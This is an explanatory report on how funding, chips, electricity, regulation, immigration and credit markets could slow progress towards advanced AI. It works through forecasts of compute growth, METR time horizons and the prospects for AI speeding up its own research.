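# Social and political obstacles that could slow the development of advanced AI

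## The obstacles and what they could delay

For more than a decade, AI has improved fairly steadily as companies have spent more each year on larger systems and researchers have found ways to get the same results with less computing power. Many forecasts of when machines will do most human work extrapolate these two trends. But the trends depend on investors continuing to provide money, chip factories (especially those in Taiwan) continuing to ship, power companies connecting new data centres, and governments and voters allowing the work to continue. A recession, a war, sabotage by a rival state or a hostile law could interrupt any of this, and advanced AI would then arrive later than the technology alone allows.

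### What might arrive late

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by doing most human work at or below human cost. The comparison comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has used the term since 2016 (Muehlhauser 2019, *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*). The definition is based on AI's effects, and Open Philanthropy's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* allows for systems that transform society while lacking many human abilities. This makes the term vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that even if AI outperformed people in a wide range of jobs, it would be far from obvious when the resulting change had become comparable to an industrial revolution.

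Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined here by ability, as AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but some people use the term differently. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has collected definitions that include $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs one of the tests on which Astra did best, replied that a top score on its test does not prove AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The loosest definitions leave little progress towards AGI for obstacles to delay, but a demanding one leaves plenty.

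A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. The useful ones give a probability for each date (say, 20% by 2029 and 50% by 2035) instead of a single year. Many are conditional on there being no war, crash or ban, so a reader who treats them as unconditional will expect AI too soon if those events are at all likely.

### How far along AI is

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR sets the length of each task by measuring how long skilled people take to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, put the time horizons of the best systems of 2025 at just over two hours at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, doubling about every seven months. Those figures are now out of date. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows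 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on METR's original chart at four months, and METR has since had to add far longer tasks to its set. The title of METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as both rapidly improving and "getting harder to measure".

Progress in AI is uneven. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research work than the charts imply, and that the gap is growing. Whether he is right matters for slow obstacles, because a law that takes five years to pass cannot delay something that is three years away.

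### What a frontier project consumes

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Building such a system takes money, chips, electricity, researchers, and legal and political permission.

Most of the money goes into capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). A single training run costs far less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates the cost of computation for one at about $500 million, and at $1–10 billion for the next generation. The rest of the hardware serves customers and runs experiments, and research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on computation.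 An obstacle that did not affect the final training run could therefore still slow the research leading up to it.

Chips turn the money into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and training compute has been growing four- or fivefold a year, partly because chips get cheaper for the work they do and partly because budgets grow. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), some of whose estimates rest on a consultancy's work, puts accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations, at half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model. It estimates that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs $3–5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid, and that a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. Faster chips soon make the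 old ones obsolete, so a developer that stops buying falls behind within a few years even if it keeps all the chips it has.

Electricity and skilled people are harder to obtain quickly. Power and cooling equipment takes years to put in place. Research staff account for another quarter to half of development cost, because few people can do the work and they command very high pay. Many of them are migrants, so politics can affect the supply. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) warns that restrictive American immigration policy could drive away the foreign talent that makes up most of the workforce at leading technology companies.

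Developers need permission to build advanced AI, which is easy to forget because they have mostly had it. This includes planning consent for a data centre, a licence to export chips, the right to train on other people's writing, and the absence of a law against developing advanced AI at all. Governments have begun to make this permission explicit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes new rules that impose thresholds, licences and compulsory tests on developers before they may scale up further.

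| Obstacle | Input it acts on | How it slows AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investors or lenders withdraw, or a recession comes | Money, and through it everything else | Companies order fewer chips and postpone data centres |
| War over Taiwan | Chips | The factories stop, or cannot ship |
| Export controls (government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making tools to certain countries) | Chips, in the countries they target | Developers there train on fewer or older chips |
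| Sabotage, or the threat of it, as in the proposed deterrence arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) | Chips and power supply already in place | A state disables a rival's project or deters it from starting |
| Public opposition and regulation | Permission, and electricity where objectors block sites or power lines | Developers wait for approval, scale down or move |
| Immigration limits | Researchers | Laboratories hire fewer people, or hire them elsewhere |

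A shortage causes less delay if developers can substitute something else for what is missing. Economists call inputs complementary when each is of little use without the others, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this idea to AI research. If AI agents can do only some parts of the research process, human labour remains a bottleneck however many chips a company owns. If they can do all of it, a shortage of researchers no longer matters, but the agents still need chips to run their experiments. This explains the interest in software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms fast enough to speed up progress without more hardware. To the extent that this works, losing access to new chips would cause much less delay.

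### Technical obstacles and social ones

Social and political obstacles come from what people choose to fund, fight over, allow or forbid. Technical obstacles would remain even if everyone wanted the work to go ahead and had the money for it. They include algorithms that fail to learn what they should, too little good data, and physical limits on how fast chips can move information between memory and processor.

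Sceptics of early dates for advanced AI have often pointed to technical obstacles. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) disputed a prediction of AGI by 2027, citing poor reasoning, scarce data and fabricated answers. Its evidence on reasoning included a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. Live Science reports that two years later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a newer test in the same series under the test's neutral set-up, and 99.9% with specialised software around the model. This shows how quickly a technical obstacle can be overcome, though it does not resolve every obstacle Kannegieter listed.

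The two kinds of obstacle are also overcome by different things. More research will not lift a ban, for example, but fear of a rival might. Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks between AGI and superintelligence, most of which also apply to developing AGI, and suggest what might counter each one. For shortages of data or resources, or for research that gets harder as it matures, the counters are mostly better methods, greater efficiency and more building. For "deliberate slowdown", they are commercial pressure and the race between states.

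Electricity supply shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of obstacle. Data centres consumed 416 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to *From Grid to Chip* (2026), which describes construction delays around the world and finds bottlenecks at every stage from planning to the start of operations. A company with the chips and money for a new site may be unable to switch it on because the local lines cannot carry the load and new equipment will take years to arrive, or because neighbours objected and the authorities refused a permit for a new line. The first problem can also lead to the second if a large data centre strains supply and pushes up household bills, customers complain to politicians, and the next application fails. Fitzgerald notes that in October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because of late "third party capacity deliveries". That phrase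 could refer to delays caused by missing equipment or by missing permits.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews studies suggesting that training compute could keep growing at its recent pace until about 2030 before chip manufacturing or energy production sets a fundamental limit. If those studies are right, power shortages in the next few years will come mainly from approvals, queues and construction times rather than physical limits. A company can sometimes avoid these delays by building in another country.

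### Delay or prevention

Preventing advanced AI would require every state able to build it to refrain indefinitely, and nothing in the history of international regulation suggests they would. Obstacles can realistically only delay it, and the delay can be short. For example, in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports.

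How long an obstacle delays advanced AI depends largely on whether it halts progress for a while or slows it down. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. At that pace, a capability that needs a thousand times today's effective compute is three years away. A one-year halt would make it four years. An obstacle that doubles the time each tenfold increase takes would make it six, and would delay more distant capabilities by longer.

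Forecasters sometimes use "derailment" to mean a non-technical event that delays transformative AI past the forecast date. A two-year interruption might derail a forecast for 2030 but make no difference to one for 2050. A delay can be valuable even if it doesn't derail a forecast. Kannegieter argues that an extra decade would give researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to build trust, and would remove the excuse for desperate measures.

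### Invention or use

Some obstacles slow the invention of a capability, and others slow its use once it exists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, medical AI that diagnoses as well as a doctor in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. Programmers, who did not need anyone's approval, widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release.

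Slow adoption directly delays transformative AI, which requires the economy to change, but not AGI, which is defined by what a system can do. It could still delay AGI indirectly. Revenue from use pays for the next round of chips, so if hospitals, banks and factories hold back for long enough, investment may fall, which would slow AI development. This effect is weakest where AI companies use their own systems for research, because they don't need approval from outside regulators or customers. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 which claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. An effect of that kind could keep AI development moving even while most of the economy was slow to adopt existing models.

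### One developer or the whole frontier

An obstacle that severely slows one company or country may barely delay the frontier. Export controls that hold back a follower do not slow the leader. Stopping the leader delays the frontier by roughly its lead over the next developer, or about six months if that developer is six months behind and keeps going. The delay is longer if the followers had been keeping up by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, because distillation alone cannot take them past the model they copy.

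National rules have the same problem. Genewein and colleagues warn that development may move to countries with weaker oversight, in which case a strict law would change where the work happens more than when. Developers can't avoid an obstacle by moving if it affects something they all depend on. The most widely shared input is probably advanced chips, since one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes so much of the world's supply.

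### When an obstacle speeds AI up

The table above lists rivalry between states as a source of war, export controls and sabotage, but rivalry also brings in public money. CFG, a European think tank, thinks governments facing very rapid progress might impose strict rules for fear of losing control, or might join with companies to build military AI before their adversaries do. It notes that some Americans already want a new Manhattan Project. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that believing AI will transform society creates pressure to build it first, whether or not the belief is sound.

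However, Kannegieter points out that a government convinced the race will end within three years might try to speed up research by nationalising its laboratories or shutting out foreign researchers, and either step could stifle that research instead.

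## What happens to AI progress if spending stops growing

Frontier developers' training compute grows several-fold each year, mostly because they spend more money. If their annual spending stopped growing, training compute would still increase, but only as fast as chips' performance per dollar improved. This would be much milder than a crash in spending, but under some assumptions it would still delay advanced AI by many years. Under others, the delay would be short because better algorithms would make up for the slower growth in compute.

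### Spending times price-performance

Training compute equals spending multiplied by price-performance, the computation that one dollar of hardware buys. The growth rates multiply too. If spending rises 2.5-fold in a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation, training compute grows 3.5-fold. If spending stays flat, only the 1.4 remains. (The length of the training run is a third factor, which adds a little and will probably soon stop adding.)

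Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, reached almost the same numbers in 2025 by comparing the hardware behind successive models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Its site at Abilene was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 chips of a much newer generation in 2026. That is about a 160-fold increase in raw computing power over four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Better price-performance accounts for about 1.4-fold a year of that growth, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

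Nesov estimates that a frontier training system, including chips, networking and buildings, cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–35 billion in 2026. If that trend continued, one would cost $140–150 billion in 2028 and about $900 billion in 2030. He thought the 2028 system would be borderline affordable and the 2030 one unaffordable, unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. His view of 2028 now looks too cautious, given how much the big technology companies are spending in 2026. His view of 2030 still looks reasonable, because a single $900 billion system would cost more than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together are spending on everything they build this year. Whether investors stop before then depends on revenue and credit.

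If training compute grows by a factor of *g* per year, a capability that needs a thousand times today's compute is ln 1000 / ln *g* years away. That is about 5.5 years at 3.55-fold growth, and about 20.5 years at the 1.4-fold growth that would remain if spending froze. Each year of compute progress at the old rate would then take nearly four years. This slowdown is much sharper than the one in the scenario AI 2027, where growth in compute and algorithms only halves after 2028, an assumption that *Comments on AI 2027* already considers implausible.

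Actual growth in late 2026 lies between Nesov's two rates. According to *AI scaling* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is close to the growth implied by spending and price-performance. The four big companies' capital expenditure in the third quarter was 1.84 times that of a year before, and multiplying this by the 1.4-fold yearly improvement in price-performance gives about 2.6. Frontier training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while if developers give them a larger share of it.

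| Yearly growth in training compute | What would produce it | Years for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | The recent pace of the largest training runs | 4.3 |
| 3.55x | Funding rises as it did from 2022 to 2026 | 5.5 |
| 2.5x | Training compute grows in line with chip sales since 2024 | 7.5 |
| 1.55x | Spending rises 10% a year | 15.8 |
| 1.4x | Spending stays flat | 20.5 |

The bottom row may be too pessimistic. AI companies would probably keep growing slowly as more people adopted their products, and in debate with his critics Nesov accepted about 1.55-fold growth as plausible from 2028 to 2045. Competition could also reduce Nvidia's very high margins, but only once. Nesov calculated that removing every avoidable margin would save at most 2.8 of the 22.5 years that a 2,000-fold increase takes at the flat-spending rate.

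The estimate could also be too optimistic. Price-performance improves because of heavy research spending, which chip companies fund from chip sales. If AI companies stopped increasing their orders, research budgets would stop growing too, and the 1.4 figure might fall. Sales of chips for phones and other electronics would still fund some of the research. Nobody has seen what happens to chip research after a boom on this scale, so 1.4 is best treated as a continuation of the historical trend.

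### Slowing that starts before the money stops

Developers have been getting more computation from each chip by running it for longer. Epoch AI found that, across 38 large language models, training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

It makes little economic sense for training runs to get much longer than nine months, because algorithms and chips improve while a run is under way, and a rival who starts later can use the better ones. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, together they improve at a continuous rate *r* of ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year. A run of length *L* that must finish on a fixed date then accomplishes an amount proportional to *L* × e<sup>−*rL*</sup>, because every extra month of running means starting a month earlier with worse algorithms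 and chips. This amount is largest when *L* = 1/*r*, or 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2). On the current trend, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, though it could be as late as 2029.

Once training runs stop getting longer, training compute grows more slowly even if budgets keep rising. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a conversation recorded in 2025, Yafah Edelman estimated that compute would then grow 2.5- to 3-fold a year, down from the fivefold that people had got used to. Developers could maintain fivefold growth for a couple of years by training on whole clusters instead of parts of them. xAI, for example, seems to have trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips when its cluster held between 100,000 and 200,000. Edelman doubted that developers would make this change.

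If spending stopped growing, a company could still enlarge its final training runs for a while by using compute that now goes to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. A company with that split that could buy no more chips could make its final run up to ten times larger by giving up experiments. At Nesov's faster rate, that equals about 1.8 years of growth. However, the company would find fewer better algorithms, because it finds them through those experiments.

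Construction is slow as well. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which Edelman and Anson Ho published in September 2025, starts from the premise that investors expand in steps when returns are uncertain. They pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, wait until the resulting products earn something, and then decide about the next, rather than paying for a thousandfold expansion at once. The wait gets longer with each step because bigger systems need things that take longer to build.

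| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

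Edelman and Ho's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year to the lead time. At the time, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and its stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

This estimate comes from a handful of building projects, and Edelman and Ho say the effect could be half as large. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, a job that normally takes one to two years. A government in a hurry could pay for similar speed, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. But late deliveries made Microsoft cut its planned spending in October 2026. If the estimate is even roughly right, some slowing is likely even if no one loses faith in AI.

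Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, also expects a slowdown. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He expected several more gains in 2026, including a batch of new compute, further engineering improvements and larger budgets for running models on each problem. Those larger budgets can lengthen time horizons on a test that ignores cost. He expected less after 2026 because training by trial and error works best on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and because some early growth in AI chips came from diverting existing factory capacity, which companies can do only once.

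Ord also thinks people overrate what scaling has achieved. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that each halving of a model's remaining error has taken about a million times more compute. A millionfold increase takes about 11 years at Nesov's faster rate and 41 at the slower one. But models became far more useful while this error fell only slightly, so the error is a poor guide to when a particular ability will appear. Ord's prediction about 2027 is still untested, and the rapid progress of 2026 is consistent with it.

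### From compute to time horizons

Figures for compute don't by themselves give a date for any capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, supplied the missing link for METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations. The first makes the horizon *Y* a function of algorithmic efficiency *A* times training compute *C*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

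Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms is thus worth exactly as much as doubling the compute. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>

Here *E* is experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the supply of experiments limits progress, so the equation does not include researchers, human or artificial.

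Dividing the second equation by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to *E*<sup>λ</sup>/*A*<sup>β</sup>. This rate stays steady only if *E*<sup>λ</sup> and *A*<sup>β</sup> grow equally fast, which means algorithms must grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would slow as the remaining ideas got harder to find. So when a company stops buying chips, its training runs stop growing and its algorithms also improve more slowly.

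The growth rate of the horizon is the growth of *C* plus the growth of *A*, multiplied by the percentage γ by which the horizon lengthens for each extra 1% of training compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, the whole thing reduces to one line:

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Between 2019 and 2025 both the horizon and compute grew at constant rates, which in this model is possible only if γ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon. With Nesov's figures, the model implies that flat spending would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from seven months to about 26.

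Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer varied the compute but kept its methods almost the same. If γ is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should produce straight lines with the same slope. Lines with a shared slope fitted the 30 data points well, with an R-squared of 0.906 (1 would be perfect). The lines flattened slightly at the top, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest models short of data. Correcting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949.

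That is decent support for the first equation over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families. Qwen's horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and Llama's were measured less carefully than METR would normally measure them. The second equation was not tested. A constant γ is equally compatible with clever researchers mattering more than experiments, in which case a chip shortage would slow progress less.

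Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, reported in the press in September 2025, in which growth stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that price-performance would keep improving as before and that the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue. Under these assumptions, AI reaches 50% reliability in 2033 on tasks that take a person one month, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. It reaches 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than under the trend.

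The delays of four and seven years differ because a slowdown affects only the progress that remains when it begins, so later milestones are delayed more. If growth falls to the flat-spending rate, a milestone that was due one year after the slowdown began on the old trend arrives almost three years late, and one that was due three years after it began arrives more than eight years late. Models reach any given length of task at 80% reliability later than at 50%, so more of the progress towards 80% falls in the slow period.

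Adding human researchers to the second equation makes little difference to the paper's forecast, because halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of horizons by about 45%. But if γ declines as compute grows, an assumption that fits the data slightly better, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven. The main forecast therefore understates the delay if scaling brings diminishing returns.

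### How the forecast looks after 2026

Whitfill and colleagues assumed that time horizons double every seven months, as METR had estimated, but recently they have doubled about every four months. This faster growth shortens the forecast delays, because models get further before the slowdown begins.

The best systems of 2025 had time horizons of about two hours at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take roughly 6.4 doublings at 50% reliability and 8.6 at 80%. If horizons double every seven months, a rough calculation puts those milestones in late 2029 and early 2031, well into the slow period. If they double every four months, the milestones fall in early and late 2028. A slowdown that began in the middle of 2028 would then come too late to affect the 50% milestone. Even if compute growth dropped to the flat-spending rate at the start of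 2028, the 80% milestone would slip by about two and a half years, compared with seven years under the seven-month doubling time.

Larger spending plans also postpone the slowdown. If the horizon doubles every four months, each additional year of fast growth makes the horizon eight times longer by the time growth slows. But budgets get harder to keep multiplying as they grow, and annual spending of more than $700 billion is harder to double than OpenAI's $15 billion.

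Simply putting the new doubling time into the old model would be a mistake, though, because the model's central result depends on horizons and compute both growing at constant rates. Horizon growth has sped up, while the supply of new AI chips has grown no faster than 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so something other than the total amount of hardware has contributed. Developers may have moved compute into the kinds of training that most improve results on METR's tasks, as Ord's remarks about checkable answers suggest. That would be a one-off gain, and a freeze in spending would still slow progress as much as Whitfill and colleagues predict. Or AI may have started to speed up the research itself, in which case their second equation omits the most important factor.

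### Whether better algorithms could replace missing chips

Whitfill and colleagues exclude software-only acceleration from their model, and they say the model holds only until such an acceleration begins. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Growth in effective compute is the product of algorithmic improvement and growth in training hardware. If algorithms now improve threefold a year, a common estimate, and hardware grows 3.55-fold, effective compute grows about 10.7-fold a year. If spending froze, hardware would grow only 1.4-fold a year.

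| What algorithms do after the freeze | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| There is no freeze | 10.7x | 2.9 |
| Slow down as much as compute does, as in the Whitfill model | 1.9x | 11.0 |
| Go on improving threefold a year | 4.2x | 4.8 |
| Improve twice as fast, or ninefold a year | 12.6x | 2.7 |

If spending stopped growing, AI progress would be delayed by about eight years if algorithmic progress depends on a growing supply of experiments, and by about two years if it doesn't. There would be no delay if AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and kept it there.

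The main argument for the gloomier view is that ideas about AI are easy to come up with but take a lot of compute to test, so a million artificial researchers would spend most of their time waiting for the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats this as one of the strongest objections to software-only acceleration but concludes that there is a good chance compute would not hold the process back. The answer depends mainly on whether extra research labour can substitute for experiments, for instance by choosing them better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Whitfill and a colleague tried to estimate this from changes in the relative price of labour and compute, with inconclusive results.

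Other modellers assume that progress depends less on hardware. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the pace of progress as research productivity multiplied by the square root of research compute, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. Productivity rises with AI capability. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast when AI surpasses human scientists in every field as when AI first automates machine-learning engineering. If compute froze at the earlier milestone, progress to the later one would still accelerate, and would take about 40% of the time implied by the starting pace. That estimate depends mostly on the tenfold figure, which is an assumption.

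*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to replace such assumptions with measurements. Tom Cunningham and his co-authors define self-sustaining acceleration as AI systems speeding up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Raising the score by one point takes about 15% more effective compute. So if each extra point makes AI research about 15% more productive, and algorithms improve in proportion, one point of progress is enough to produce the next. Above that threshold progress speeds up by itself, and below it progress peters out unless people add more chips or researchers.

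The paper estimates that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at 9% per point. The paper considers the staff's figure very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling would be only 4% per point.

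This is the best available evidence that the loop is too weak to sustain progress if spending stops growing, but the margin is small. The 9% is an average over more than a year in which the effect was probably rising. The threshold is also sensitive to how fast algorithms are improving. The paper uses a 2024 estimate of threefold improvement a year, but cites a more recent estimate of tenfold. With the other inputs unchanged, the tenfold estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough.

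AI companies' own measures from 2026 show AI taking on a rapidly growing share of research work. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on such agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar change, from people writing code on laptops to agents writing and editing entire files. Citing it, *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of its coding agent, and that output per person has risen eightfold.

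Most of these figures measure effort and volume. A researcher who spends $600 a day on agents presumably finds them useful, but eight times as much code does not mean eight times as many discoveries, especially if experiments are the bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a comparison from Anthropic that comes closer to measuring research judgement. When Claude and human researchers faced the same decisions about AI research, the April 2026 model did better than the humans 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the 2025 models. The lead is modest, and Anthropic, which measured it, has an interest in the result.

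Outsiders who have directly tested AI's contribution to algorithms have found it to be smaller. METR used a public contest in which programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and they made only small contributions. However, the models started from code that experts had already optimised heavily, and training a small model is an imperfect stand-in for frontier research.

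*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation that fits both kinds of evidence. It compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. When a company first uses agents, they quickly find many easy improvements and progress jumps. The gains then shrink until someone builds a more capable agent. On this view, the companies' figures for 2026 may reflect a burst of easy gains, which would not be enough to replace several years of missing hardware.

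In a July note (METR, 2026), Whitfill and Cunningham, who between them led the work on the compute-slowdown model and the economists' paper, list many reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out. They do not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and conclude that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Whitfill's own forecast of long delays is therefore best read as a forecast of what happens if software-only acceleration fails.

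Even excellent new algorithms might not sustain progress, because many improvements work best on large systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, an advance in algorithms adds nothing until a developer has enough compute to exploit it, and capabilities stagnate soon after compute stops growing. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit ever larger systems because they expected to have such systems. A freeze in spending would give them a strong reason to look for algorithms that don't depend on growing compute.

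## How investors, lenders and recessions could limit the money

For most of the AI boom, a few very profitable companies built data centres out of their own earnings, without needing anyone else's agreement. By the autumn of 2026 most of them were spending more than they earned, so whether AI spending keeps growing now also depends on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds within weeks.

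### Where the money comes from

Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. Singh reports in *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?* that in the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Amazon's deficit was nearly $35 billion, compared with a small surplus a year earlier. Of the four biggest spenders, only Microsoft had money left over, about $18.6 billion.

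These four companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarters, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Microsoft's surplus is no use to Amazon, so the other four were about $50 billion short between them. If nobody had lent to them or bought their shares, and they had had no savings, total spending would have fallen by about 22%, to $180 billion. That is still 70% more than a year earlier. A complete loss of outside finance would therefore stop the largest companies from spending more each year, but it would not end the building. (The calculation flatters them a little, because it leaves nothing for dividends or old debts.)

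A recession would also reduce the companies' own cash, since much of it comes from advertising and shopping. Growth in both was already modest. According to NDTV Profit, Alphabet's search revenue grew 12% in the year to September, down from 19% in March, and Amazon's online stores grew only 2%.

The companies borrow to cover the gap, most simply by selling bonds. The price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, is one sign of how worried lenders are. At the end of October, Singh reports, insuring $10 million of Alphabet's debt cost about $84,000 a year. The price for the same amount of debt reached a record $175,400 a year for the chip company Broadcom, and $266,500 for SpaceX, which has its own AI business.

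Insurance against default costs much more for smaller companies' debt. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has about $50 billion of debt. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz cites a Reuters report that the company's credit default swaps, which provide this insurance, had reached 1,314 basis points (13.14% of the insured debt per year) and that some of its bonds yielded nearly 18%. If lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, that swap price implies a 22% chance of default each year, compared with 1.4% for Alphabet. Both figures overstate the chance of default because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking on the risk.

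These differences largely determine who has to stop building first. Alphabet could probably borrow the $40 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre at about 6% and pay $2.4 billion a year in interest. At 18%, the interest would be $7.2 billion a year.

Companies that cannot borrow cheaply in the bond market can turn to banks or to private credit, meaning loans from investment funds. *Progress and peril*, part of the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, lists private credit among the sources of finance for AI infrastructure. These funds run short of money when their investors want to withdraw it. Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR have all limited withdrawals from private credit funds, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. Such limits keep a fund from having to sell its loans in a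 hurry, but they also make people warier of investing in it.

Some banks are trying to lend less to data centres. Omni's *Oro för AI-utbyggnaden*, a summary of reporting by the Financial Times, says that ING and Société Générale have tried to sell $800 million of such loans. That is less than the five big companies spend in a day, so it is stronger evidence that these banks are cautious than that money is running short.

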